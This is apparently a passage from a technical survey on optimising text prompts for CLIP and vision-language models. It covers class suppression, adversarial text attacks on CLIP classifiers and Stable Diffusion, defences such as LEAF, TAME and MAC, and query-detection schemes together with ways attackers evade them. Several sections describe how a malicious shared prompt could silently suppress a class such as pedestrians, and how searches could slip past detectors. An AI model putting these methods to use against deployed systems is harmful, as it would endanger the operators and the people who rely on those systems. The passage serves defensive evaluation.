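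With ResNet-50 and one image per class, the resulting templates averaged 61.1 per cent over 11 datasets, compared with 59.6 for CoOp, 58.8 for OpenAI's best hand-written templates and 55.6 for "a photo of a {}". More than half of the 1.5-point lead over CoOp comes from a dataset of aircraft, where CoOp scored 9.6 per cent, worse than "a photo of a {}". On the other ten datasets, the lead averages 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that natural language limits overfitting when data are so scarce.

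Showing ChatGPT bad templates as well as good ones helped. The average fell to 60.1 per cent when ChatGPT received only the best 30 templates, and to 59.0 per cent when it only paraphrased good ones. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5. With 500 requests per set, 50 attempts of ten rounds worked best on ImageNet. Five attempts of 100 rounds scored 1.3 points lower, probably because ChatGPT kept producing variations of one idea.

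Liu and colleagues put the cost of one run over all 11 datasets at about $100, but this covers only ChatGPT. The program scores 12,000 templates per dataset. Even at one image per class, ImageNet has 1,000 training images, so a label-only service would have to return 12 million labels. At the previous section's price of 0.12 cents per call, that would cost $14,400. For EuroSAT, which has ten training images at one per class, the cost would be $144.

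### Evolving a description for each class

A shared template gives CLIP no information about how two species of bird differ. *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (Han, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to evolve descriptions for each class. GPT-4 first writes 30 descriptions per class. In each of ten rounds, it produces several new versions of the descriptions by replacing the 15 it rates least useful, then combines these versions into one more. The version with the highest accuracy on labelled images goes into the next round.

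GPT-4 also receives feedback about CLIP's mistakes. For each class, the program lists the classes that CLIP confuses with it, meaning any whose cosine similarity with an image is more than 90 per cent of the correct class's. The list therefore includes near misses that can't be seen from labels alone. The program also records which earlier descriptions raised or lowered accuracy. Without this feedback, accuracy fell by 5.1 points on EuroSAT, 3.0 on flowers and 0.9 on Caltech101.

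Over nine datasets with ViT-B/32, the evolved descriptions averaged 68.09 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.62 for CuPL and 61.69 for CLIP's usual template. For a flower called "Prince of Wales Feathers", CuPL's descriptions covered the prince's heraldic badge, while the evolved ones described the plant. Han and colleagues credit the information about related classes and the feedback from CLIP.

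Selection can use a loss instead of accuracy. In *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (2024), a language model rewrites sets of visual attributes for each class, and the search keeps the set with the lowest loss. The initial attributes have little to do with the class, so the search has to rely on the loss to find relevant ones.

### Giving the optimiser the failed images

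A confusion list identifies the mistakes but not what in the image caused them. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, address this with cross-modal visual feedback (CMVF), which they tested on generative VLMs that answer questions about images. A second VLM, the optimiser, first describes what is relevant in each image that the answering VLM got wrong. It does this without the wrong answer or the correct one, so it can't invent an explanation to fit them. It then receives both answers, summarises the recurring problems and rewrites the prompt. CMVF repeatedly revises a single prompt, without a population or crossover. The finished prompt is ordinary text and adds no model calls when in use.

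CMVF had the highest average accuracy on each of the four target models, beating the next-best method by 2.4 points on average. Its prompt for chart questions contains an instruction to read the axis labels, units and legend first. For a text-reading task, TextGrad, which rewrites prompts without using the images, produced a prompt with an instruction to ignore any text the model could not verify visually. The model scored 63.8 per cent with that prompt and 71.5 per cent with CMVF's.

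The researchers attribute the improvement to the images, but their ablation on Qwen3.5-4B gives the summary a larger part:

| Feedback to the optimiser | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| TextGrad | 70.3 |
| Equally long feedback, no images | 71.9 |
| General captions of the images | 72.2 |
| Descriptions relevant to the question | 72.8 |
| The same descriptions, summarised with the errors | 75.0 |

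Replacing image-free feedback with relevant descriptions added 0.9 points, and summarising the descriptions added another 2.2. Optimisation took 2.6 hours, compared with 2.1 for TextGrad.

### Searching with 250 calls

Customers of a paid service may be able to afford only a few hundred calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, developed BudgetAPO for this situation and tested it on language models, not VLMs. One call scores one prompt on one example. The method spends its first 16 calls on the starting prompt to measure σ, the standard deviation of the scores across examples. It then chooses the number of examples on which to test every later prompt:

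n = (σ / 0.10)², rounded and kept between 10 and 30

The search tests each prompt on n examples, a number chosen to aim for a standard error of about 10 percentage points. In each round, a language model sees up to three failed examples and writes two new prompts. The search keeps a new prompt only if it beats the current one on the same n examples. When the standard deviation of the scores, σ, is 0.48, n is 23 and a budget of 250 calls allows four rounds. When σ is 0.23, n is 10 and the same budget allows eleven rounds.

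BudgetAPO averaged 63.5 per cent across seven tasks and five language models, compared with 61.5 for the best of its five competitors and 59.0 for the starting prompt. GEPA's initial evaluation can use up the whole budget, so it returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86 per cent of its runs, compared with 13 per cent for BudgetAPO.

Class suppression would be harder on this budget, because the search has to measure error on two groups of classes. If 25 images were split evenly among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, only ten would come from the four forget classes, so a single image would change the forget error by 10 percentage points.

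### Could a word-level search suppress a class?

The prompt searches described above all try to improve a model's performance or reproduce a picture. A literature search found no word-level method for suppressing classes, although one may exist elsewhere. The nearest work is on language models. *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier methods that use hand-written instructions or examples with false labels, and itself trains a soft prompt.

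The following is therefore inference. Selection requires only a ranking, so the sum of the retain and forget losses that Kuwana and colleagues minimise could replace F in ProAPO. The caller would convert the average cosines to probabilities with the softmax, compute both losses on labelled images and keep the candidates with the lowest total. Suppose two templates had the forget losses from the earlier dog example, 3.38 and 1.41, and retain losses of 0.05 and 0.51 on a photograph of a car. Their totals would be 3.43 and 1.92, so selection would keep the second template.

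If the service returned only labels, the search could maximise H. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, forget error could take five values and retain accuracy seven, so many templates would tie. With 16 images per class, the two measures would have more than 6,000 possible combinations. But H ignores which wrong labels the model gives, so the caller would need an extra term for how evenly the wrong labels are spread to favour scattered errors.

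The search should probably be limited to shared templates. If it could also write a separate description for "dog", it could choose one that matches no photograph, which would be much like deleting the class. The library would also need to change, since existing libraries contain texts meant to help CLIP. A language model given good and bad examples, as in the ChatGPT search, might adapt more easily, because the score defines what counts as good.

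### Words compared with vectors

The clearest advantage of word prompts is in access, but they are also easier to move between models. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for prompts optimised on CLIP's ResNet-50 version and then used unchanged on three other versions. CuPL involves no optimisation. CoOp and the ChatGPT search used 16 images per class, and ProAPO used one.

| CLIP version | Plain template | CoOp (vectors) | ChatGPT search | CuPL, no search | ProAPO |
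|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 60.6 | 20.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 61.9 | 31.7 | 62.2 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.6 | 39.5 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 69.9 |

CoOp's vectors failed on the other versions, presumably because each version learned its own text encoder, so the same vector has a different meaning in each. The texts still worked but kept little of the gain from searching. ChatGPT's template beat the plain one by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on the new models, and ProAPO beat the unsearched CuPL descriptions by 0.2 to 0.7. A suppressing template might transfer less well than these because it would rely on a particular model's errors.

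Word-level prompts are readable, but their meaning may not explain why they work. For photographs of cars, the ChatGPT search returned "A {} featuring a wide range of color options for easy selection", which sounds like a sales catalogue. In results reported by Han and colleagues, WaffleCLIP, which replaces class descriptions with random characters, averaged 64.00 per cent, almost the same as the 64.16 per cent for a method with real descriptions.

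Vectors can do more when there are enough images to fit them. This table gives the average accuracy that Qu and colleagues report over 11 datasets with ResNet-50.

| Images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAPO | 64.6 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| CoOp | 59.6 | 62.3 | 66.8 | 69.9 | 73.4 |

ProAPO reached only 67.2 per cent even when Qu and colleagues let it search on the test images, so more training images would hardly have helped. CoOp's use of true gradients doesn't fully explain the difference between it and ProAPO. On EuroSAT, CBBT reached 77.3 per cent with the same encoder and only estimated gradients. ProAPO reached 58.3 per cent on this dataset with 16 images per class, and 62.2 per cent when it searched on the test images.

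CLIP's vocabulary allows about 10⁷⁵ sequences of 16 tokens, but ProAPO can use only what is in its library, and a language model tends to write fluent English. A wider search could include nonsense and misspellings, which can abruptly change a prompt's meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives the example of changing one character to turn "bear" into "beer".

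## Attacks through the text, and defences against them

A classifier built on CLIP depends on its shared prompt, its class names and the images it receives. Someone who can tamper with any of these can change the labels it assigns. Most research on CLIP's security deals with tampered images, so researchers have tested text attacks less and developed fewer defences against them.

### Where an attacker can get in

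| What the attacker alters | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can query | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared prompt | The class names and some labelled images, but not necessarily the weights | Class scores or labels, from the service or from a copy of the model | The model fails on chosen classes and still recognises the rest |
| A class name or caption | The original text | Text embeddings or scores | The edited text no longer matches the right images |
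| An image | Usually the weights | Gradients, or scores if the weights are secret | The model gives that image a wrong label |

An attack on an image affects only that image. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the model's loss and trims the total change to a fixed limit after each step. A limit of 1/255 lets each colour value change by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to see.

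Editing a class name changes that class's score on every image. In the earlier dog example, a misspelling that lowered the "dog" cosine from 0.27 to 0.23 would make the model answer "cat", which had 0.24. The texts for "cat" and "car" haven't changed, so the model still classifies their images correctly unless the misspelt text scores higher on them. The effect is close to deleting the class from the list, and the attacker doesn't need a retain loss to protect the other classes.

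Altering the shared prompt changes every class text at once. This gives the attacker the most influence, but the attacker has to search for a prompt that does the intended damage and little else.

### When a suppressing prompt becomes an attack

The search in *Black-Box Forgetting* becomes an attack when someone other than the operator chooses which classes the model forgets. The same search would work with pedestrians as the forget class in the driving system that Kuwana and colleagues imagined. The operator might get the prompt from a contractor, download it as a supposed improvement, or keep it in a settings file that someone else can edit.

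Reading the prompt would probably not reveal the problem, since the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors are mostly meaningless. Average accuracy might not reveal it either, because losing one class among many changes the average only slightly. The prompt might even look like an improvement, since accuracy on the retained classes rose on some datasets in the forgetting experiments.

However, an attacker would probably prefer the version of the forget loss that targets one wrong class, because the uniform target favours flat probabilities, which an operator who monitors confidence would notice.

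Testing each class separately is a much better check. Suppose the model normally classifies 90 per cent of a class's images correctly and the altered prompt cuts this to 4 per cent. The operator could test five labelled photographs per class and flag any class with fewer than two correct answers. This would catch the suppressed class about 98 times in 100 and would flag a healthy class about once in 2,000. On datasets on which CLIP is less accurate, such as bird species, the operator would need more photographs and should compare the results with those of a plain template.

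### Five added characters

Evolutionary search has already produced text attacks on an image generator. Stable Diffusion converts a user's description into embeddings with CLIP's text encoder and generates a picture from them. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, added a five-character nonsense word to the description and searched for the word that minimised

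cos(T(x), T(x′))

where T is the text encoder, x the original description and x′ the description with the extra word.

Their genetic algorithm ran for 50 generations of 20 candidates each, or about 1,000 per attack. It scored all of them with the text encoder and never called the image generator. An earlier attack had needed about 10,000 calls to the generator for each altered description. Scoring this way requires access to the encoder, which the attacker had because Stable Diffusion uses a published one. The genetic algorithm needs only the encoder's output, whereas gradient search also needs its weights.

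Zhuang and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with random characters, a greedy search for the five most damaging characters, and PGD adapted to text. They used 20 descriptions and generated 10 pictures for each. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the pictures and a text, so lower values mean a more effective attack.

| Aim (text compared with the pictures) | No attack | Random | Greedy | PGD | Genetic |
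|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change (original description) | 0.277 | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.226 | 0.203 |
| Remove one object (name of the object) | 0.229 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

The genetic algorithm did best at both, but its lead over PGD in removing an object was only 0.003, with standard deviations of about 0.04. The methods also had different budgets, with PGD taking 100 steps and the genetic algorithm scoring about 1,000 candidates. The random baseline appears to use a single random word per description. The best of 1,000 random words would have been a fairer baseline, because it would show how much mutation and selection add.

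To remove a particular object, the attack first has to find the parts of the embedding that represent it. For "a young man", Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten simple sentences ending in "and a young man", then compared each sentence's embedding with and without that ending. They kept only the positions where the phrase had changed the number in the same direction in all ten pairs. If the directions were random, about one position in 512 would pass this test. The search then minimised the cosine over these positions only. In one example picture, the man disappears and the snake beside him stays. In another, a bicycle disappears from in front of a brick wall.

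These pictures are the only evidence that the attack leaves everything else intact. The table shows how well the pictures match the removed object, but the paper reports no equivalent score for the objects that should stay. The objective also has no term for preserving those objects. Restricting it to certain positions determines what the search targets, but doesn't penalise changes elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues attacked chosen classes through the image, the damage spread to other classes unless the objective included them, so the same could happen here.

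The added words have no obvious meaning that explains their effect. One of them turned a picture of a bicycle against a wall into something like the robot from the film *WALL-E*. The researchers suspected that the word "wall" and a letter in the added word had combined into the film's name. But adding only that letter or the film's name barely changed the score, which was 0.293 for the original description, 0.297 with the letter and 0.291 with the film's name. Adding the full five-character word lowered it to 0.217.

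The same objective would be a poor choice for attacking a classifier through its shared prompt, because it can move every class text's embedding far from the original without changing the differences between the class scores.

### Training the text encoder against small edits

A model's owner can retrain its text encoder so that small edits to the text change the encoder's output less. *Robustness in Both Domains* describes a method for this, LEAF. LEAF measures edits by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

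The training objective compares two encoders. The original encoder processes the correct text, and the encoder in training processes an edited version. Training minimises the squared distance between their embeddings for the most harmful edit that the attack can find:

minimise over θ: Σ max ‖T₀(x) − T_θ(x′)‖²

Here T₀ is the original text encoder and T_θ is the one being trained. The maximum is over texts x′ within the permitted number of edits. Training this way keeps the new encoder close to the original, so the owner can use it with the existing image encoder or in an image generator.

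Existing attacks would be slow to find a harmful edit for every caption. Charmer, the attack used for evaluation, tries a test character at every position, then tries the whole alphabet at the most promising positions. LEAF instead puts a space at 50 random positions, picks the position where this does the most damage, and tries 50 random characters there. This took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 texts, compared with 15 seconds for the fastest version of Charmer and 118 seconds for a more thorough one. After one round of training, a small CLIP model's accuracy on edited texts was 59.8 per cent with LEAF and about 60.2 per cent with either version of Charmer.

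For the main results, the researchers trained the encoder on 80,000 captions for 30 rounds and tested it on AG-News, which contains news texts sorted by topic, and on ImageNet. They also used FARE, which trains the image encoder in the same way against altered pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Encoders trained against attack | ImageNet, untouched | ImageNet, altered pixels | News, untouched | News, one character edited |
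|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image encoder | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text encoder | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Changing a single character cut the original model's accuracy on news by 30 points. Training the text encoder recovered about half of this loss but lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images by 3 points. With the larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, training the text encoder alone lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised accuracy on edited news from 37.6 to 50.2 per cent.

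The table also shows that little protection carries over between images and text. Training the image encoder raised accuracy on altered images from 0 to 47.6 per cent but did not help with edited text, and training the text encoder did not help with altered images.

LEAF rejects any training edit that creates a new English word, which greatly reduces the loss of ordinary accuracy. Without this rule, the encoder learned to treat some different words as the same, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5 per cent. Training on random edits was surprisingly useful, raising accuracy on edited news by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 points for edits chosen from 50 candidates.

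In an image search, the attacker edits the query to resemble an unrelated text. The original ViT-L/14 model ranked the right image first for 49.1 per cent of queries, but only 30.7 per cent after two edits. With both encoders trained, it did so for 48.7 per cent before the edits and 40.2 per cent after them. *Robustness in Both Domains* notes that such attacks matter when people use CLIP to filter training data or detect sexual images, because an edited query could make the filter miss some of those images.

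A literature search found no test of misspelt class names in image classification, so the benefit there is unknown. The news test edits the text that the model classifies, which is a different task. Protection against a tampered shared prompt is even less certain, because LEAF trains on single-character edits, whereas a searched template may share hardly any characters with "a photo of a" and a soft prompt has no characters.

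### Prompts and counterattacks as defences

Defenders can also tune prompts. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIP's prompts to each image before classifying it. It creates 255 randomly cropped or flipped copies of the image and, from these and the original, keeps the 10% on which the model is most confident. It then adjusts a mixture of five prompts, each with vectors for the text and image encoders, to make the average prediction more confident and bring the image encoder's internal statistics closer to reference values computed from ImageNet. TAME takes one gradient step, which adds at most 0.17 seconds per image, and restores the original prompts before the next image.

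With ViT-B/16, TAME raised average accuracy over 11 datasets from 0.1 to 54.1 per cent on images attacked with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attack methods. An earlier version with a single prompt reached 53.8 per cent, so most of this protection comes from adapting to each image, not from the mixture of prompts. Prompts trained in advance and then left unchanged did much worse. The best reached 17.2 per cent, and text prompts alone reached 0.0.

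On untouched images, TAME averaged 63.4 per cent, slightly above the 63.0 per cent for the same prompts without adaptation. That comparison does not include ordinary CLIP, for which Guo and colleagues measured 65.2 per cent using hand-written prompts and the same encoder, also over 11 datasets. The defence may therefore lower accuracy by about 2 points.

Restoring the prompts after each image was essential. When Wang and colleagues let the changes accumulate across all the attacked ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 61.7 to 0.1 per cent. They suggest that errors build up or that the attacked images poison the prompts. An attacker who controls only images may therefore be able to corrupt a shared prompt if the system keeps updating it.

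Xing and colleagues leave the prompt alone and change the image again. They found that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image unusually little. Their test-time counterattack (TTC) adds such noise and measures the movement. If the embedding hardly moves, TTC changes the pixels further to push it away from its current position. Over 16 datasets, TTC raised average accuracy on attacked images from 2.7 to 39.2 per cent and lowered it on untouched images from 61.5 to 59.8 per cent. On untouched ImageNet images, however, accuracy fell by 10 points. With stronger settings, meant for attacks of up to 4/255, it fell from 59.7 to 34.0 per cent.

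In these experiments, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker could include the counterattack in the gradient calculation, but report no results. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) tested their own defence, MAC, against such an attack. MAC counterattacks on two versions of each image and strengthens the counterattack when the image seems more corrupted. The table gives average accuracy on ten datasets under attack. R-TPT is a defence that tunes the text prompt for each image.

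| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Attack designed for MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 6.8 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| R-TPT | 37.5 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| MAC | 45.2 | 47.4 | 17.5 |

MAC lost 28 points when the attacker took it into account. Kim and Um emphasise that MAC still beat TTC in the last column. But that attack targets MAC, so the column is weak evidence of how TTC or R-TPT would do against an attacker who knew about them.

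The ordinary results already included a warning sign. All three defences did better against AutoAttack than against PGD, although researchers use AutoAttack because it is the stronger test. TAME did too, with 54.1 per cent under AutoAttack and 51.6 under PGD. This can happen when the attacker optimises the images against undefended CLIP. An image that only just fools the undefended model may be easy to correct, even if a sophisticated attack produced it.

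### Why these defences may miss an altered prompt

TTC and MAC calculate their corrections from the image embedding alone. An altered prompt corrupts the class texts but leaves that embedding correct. Even a perfect image defence would only restore the original embedding f, which the model would still compare with the attacker's text embeddings.

Most of TAME's protection comes from correcting the image encoder's statistics, although it also changes the text prompt and so could in principle undo some of the damage. On ImageNet, the correction alone raised accuracy under attack from 25.3 to 57.6 per cent, while the part of TAME that raises confidence reached only 30.5 per cent. When only the text has been altered, the image statistics need little correction, and raising confidence could make matters worse by strengthening whichever class the altered text already favours.

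Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TAME mainly addresses attacks on images. The more recent *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) also treats attacks on CLIP as changes to the image. All these defences depend on the operator's text being trustworthy. An operator can protect the text with ordinary security measures, such as restricting who may edit the prompt and checking that the file has not changed. These measures would not help if the prompt was already malicious when the operator accepted it, so each class would still need testing.

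### Obstructing the search

A model's owner could try to stop the attacker from finding a suppressing prompt by limiting queries, hiding scores or detecting suspicious patterns of use. A literature search found no tests of these measures against text-prompt search, so the evidence comes from related attacks.

Detection systems compare each query with earlier ones, because a search usually sends many similar inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this approach for altered images and a general strategy for evading it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one such system, Blacklight, cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as zero. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), later attackers adjusted the size and direction of their changes to keep their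 queries just far enough apart to avoid detection.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports the test closest to prompt search. The attacker wants to use someone else's image classifier for a different task, such as diagnosing skin lesions. The attacker places each medical image inside a frame of pixels and improves the frame using gradients estimated from the classifier's outputs. The frame resembles a shared prompt because the attacker uses the same one for every image.

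The detector converts each query into 256 numbers and calculates its average distance from the 50 most similar earlier queries. If the distance is too small, the owner blocks the account and the attacker has to open another. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary images arriving in random order. Each detection requires 51 queries, and the detector made between 83 and 97 per cent of the detections possible within that limit. In one experiment, 51,480 queries led to 980 detections, so the attacker would have needed almost a thousand accounts.

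An attacker with a copy of a similar model needs far fewer queries. When the attacker first prepared the frame on another network, the attack reached 81.2 per cent accuracy with 8,580 queries and 148 detections, compared with 79.7 per cent for the longer attack. The detection rate across all such experiments fell to between 68 and 89 per cent. Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it.

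CLIP's published weights are an even greater problem, because an attacker targeting a service that uses a published version can run the whole search on their own hardware and send the service nothing suspicious. Preparing on a public version may help less against a service that uses a private one, since soft prompts tuned for one version of CLIP failed on others.

Attackers are also hard to distinguish from customers. Someone tuning a prompt to improve accuracy repeatedly sends the same images with slightly different prompts, as does someone trying to suppress a class. The two use different losses, but the caller usually computes the loss after receiving the scores, so the provider doesn't see it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives a simpler example of false alarms, a security camera that sends a series of nearly identical pictures.

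Searches over words may leave less of a pattern, since a search like ProAPO's can run offline once the caller has the similarities for its library of texts. A text detector would have to flag that library as suspicious. AdvGuard, from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), links related text queries, but it is meant to detect attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions. Nobody appears to have tried it on prompt search.

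Hiding the scores would probably slow a search but not always prevent it. Accuracy alone was enough to guide the ChatGPT template search but not ProAPO. The effect on a suppression search could fall anywhere between these two results.

Adding noise to the scores or limiting queries has drawbacks for other users. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), on attacks that copy part of a model's weights, warns that enough noise to stop the attack could make the model less useful. A limit on queries per prompt would require the owner to keep records of what users send. To catch an attacker with many accounts, the owner would have to pool the records of all users, which threatens their privacy.

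### What a fair test needs

The results for MAC show that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows it and optimises against it. This is easier with an evolution strategy than with gradients. Kim and Um needed a special technique to pass gradients through MAC, whereas CMA-ES could treat the model and its defence as a single system and rank prompts by the final output. If the defence involves randomness, the search may need to score each prompt several times, and those calls should count towards its budget.

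The attacker should also have the same query budget with and without the defence, and the test should define a query the same way in both cases. A defence that looks perfect after 5,000 queries may fail after 20,000, so results at several budgets would show whether it stops the search or only increases the number of queries needed. If the attacker can prepare on a copy of the model, the test should allow this and report the local computation separately from calls to the service.

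Every result must be reported with accuracy on untouched inputs. For a prompt attack, this is the defended model's accuracy with the operator's original prompt, reported for each class because an average can hide losses like those TTC caused on ImageNet. A defence that blocks accounts also needs a false-alarm rate measured on customers who tune prompts legitimately. Random photographs, like those Zheng and colleagues used to set their threshold, are too easy to distinguish from a search to be a good test.

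The CIFAR-10 experiment in *Black-Box Forgetting* would be a practical starting point. A researcher could repeat its search of 8,000 candidates against a service that returns full scores, rounded scores or only labels, with and without a query detector. Forget error and retain accuracy would measure the damage. Running the same search with CoOp's ordinary loss would show how often the detector blocks users who only want a more accurate model.

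## Testing whether a suppressed class is really gone

A prompt search changes only the prompt and not CLIP's weights, so anyone who can replace the prompt gets the original classifier back. On CIFAR-10, restoring the ordinary prompt would cut Kuwana and colleagues' forget error from 96.1 per cent to 8.4 per cent.

*Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (Tan and Gong, 2025) distinguishes genuine erasure, which removes an ability from a model's parameters, from surface-level suppression, which only masks certain outputs. Prompt search can only suppress a class, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Whether this limitation matters depends on who controls the prompt and what the operator has promised.

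### When suppression is enough

Suppression is enough when the operator fixes both the prompt and the list of classes, users supply only images, and the aim is to control what the system reports. The driving system that motivated the research meets these conditions. Nobody gains much by getting it to recognise a sofa. Retaining that ability is also useful if the operator later needs the system to recognise furniture.

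Testing with the class name alone is not enough when users write the text. In an image search based on CLIP, the user's words replace the class name, and the operator can't know them in advance. Kuwana and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their method might also help keep unwanted content out of generated images, since image generators typically use a text encoder such as CLIP's and the operator would only have to tune its prompt. A user who couldn't get a picture of a "dog" could ask for a "spaniel", so the prompt would have to work for that word too.

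Suppression doesn't support a privacy claim either. Anyone with a copy of the weights can ignore the operator's prompt, and CLIP's weights are public.

### The right to be forgotten

Kuwana and colleagues nevertheless put the right to be forgotten first among the possible benefits of their work, because retraining a model without the relevant images would take an enormous amount of energy. They add that these benefits may not be immediately feasible with their paper alone.

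That right concerns data, and a prompt can't remove the influence of data from a model's weights. If someone asked a company to remove photographs of their dog from a model, a prompt that suppresses "dog" would stop the model recognising everyone's dogs, but the weights would still hold whatever the model had learned from those photographs.

The fit is better when the class is a person, as in face recognition. But the search needs labelled images of each class to be forgotten, between one and 16 in most of these experiments. The operator would have to collect photographs of the person who wants to be forgotten and send them to the model's owner, perhaps thousands of times. Afterwards, the model would still recognise that person when given an ordinary prompt.

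Tan and Gong argue that many requests would be for a model to lose a piece of knowledge or a capability rather than particular training data, because regulators, business customers and product teams usually have no access to that data. In their invented example, a carmaker wants CLIP to stop recognising a car it no longer sells. A suppressing prompt comes closer to meeting this kind of request, but only in services that use the prompt.

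### Telling a model to forget

Instead of running a search, the operator of a generative VLM can simply instruct the model not to identify certain things. *Can VLMs Truly Forget?* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLM-UnBench, a benchmark for testing such instructions. Its seven datasets cover everyday objects (COCO), indoor scenes (MIT Indoor-67), aerial photographs (AID), attributes such as colour and habitat (LAD), spatial relations (SpatialMQA), brand logos (Logo-2K+) and celebrities' faces.

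Each question comes with an image and, as a rule, four possible answers. For objects, aerial scenes and logos, two of the wrong answers belong to the same broad category as the right one, which makes guessing harder. The researchers tested 13 configurations of open models with up to 8 billion parameters, all of them on COCO and 12 on the other datasets. They compared five conditions:

- **Baseline.** The model receives only the question and the answers.
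- **Soft instruction.** The researchers list all the forget classes, ask the model not to identify or reveal them, and ask it to choose another option if the right answer involves one of them.
- **Medium instruction.** They tell the model that the listed classes have been unlearned and that it must not select them.
- **Reverse oracle.** For a photograph of a dog, they tell the model that the object is not a dog and ask for the most likely remaining answer.
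- **Hard oracle.** They tell the model that the object is a dog and that it must not choose the correct option.

These conditions include three levels of probe: the plain question, the false denial and the statement of the answer. Tan and colleagues count a concept as forgotten only if the model's responses reveal nothing about it at any level. The table shows the percentage of forget-class questions that six of the models answered correctly on COCO.

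| Model | Baseline | Soft | Medium | Reverse oracle | Hard oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 43.0 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 48.1 | 97.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.4 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.1 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 93.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 32.9 | 0.0 |

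The two realistic instructions had almost no effect. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct fell from 100 to 99.5 per cent with the soft instruction, and reached 0 only when the prompt contained the answer.

The model could have scored that 0 without looking at the image, by finding the forbidden word among the four options and choosing another, so the score is not evidence about what it can recognise. Six of the 13 configurations failed to avoid the forbidden word and answered almost every question correctly. Naming the answer sometimes raised accuracy. On the aerial photographs, SmolVLM2's accuracy rose from 72.8 to 93.2 per cent under the hard oracle.

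Scores under the realistic instructions also measure how well a model follows them. A model that followed them perfectly would score 0 per cent, whereas one that had forgotten the class and guessed would score about 25 per cent. The failure on COCO is therefore a failure to follow instructions, and larger commercial models might well do better. They would still have to recognise the class or its name to avoid it.

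The results were less uniform on the other datasets. This table gives Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's accuracy, in per cent, without an instruction and with the soft one.

| Dataset | Forget classes | Retain classes |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 100 → 99.5 | 98.8 → 99.4 |
| Indoor scenes | 97.7 → 90.7 | 96.7 → 97.0 |
| Celebrities | 95.3 → 94.7 | 98.0 → 98.5 |
| Logos | 96.0 → 92.0 | 97.3 → 98.3 |
| Aerial photographs | 80.0 → 59.2 | 84.7 → 86.3 |
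| Habitat | 55.3 → 14.7 | 36.0 → 39.0 |
| Colour | 48.0 → 24.3 | 46.8 → 61.2 |
| Spatial relations | 30.0 → 10.7 | 34.7 → 55.0 |

The instruction had the most effect where the model was least accurate to begin with. Perhaps it can change an answer only when the model is uncertain. Retain accuracy rose on every dataset, probably because the instruction also rules out wrong answers. If "red" is a forget class and the object is blue, a model that avoids "red" has one fewer wrong answer to choose from. Deleting forget classes from CLIP's list has the same side effect.

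Qwen3-VL's "Thinking" versions scored close to chance on most of the datasets, even without an instruction. Tan and colleagues attribute this to weaker performance on multiple-choice questions, not to better forgetting. Their scoring program may also be responsible, because it takes the first digit from 0 to 3 in the output, and a model that reasons before it answers could easily write such a digit in its reasoning.

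None of this refutes the results on CLIP. Tan and colleagues used handwritten instructions without optimising them, and they tested generative models, which have to interpret an instruction. CLIP doesn't follow instructions; its prompt changes the embeddings of the class texts, and a search can measure the effect of each change. An optimised prompt might suppress more in a generative model than these instructions did, but VLM-UnBench doesn't test this.

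### Other questions and other images

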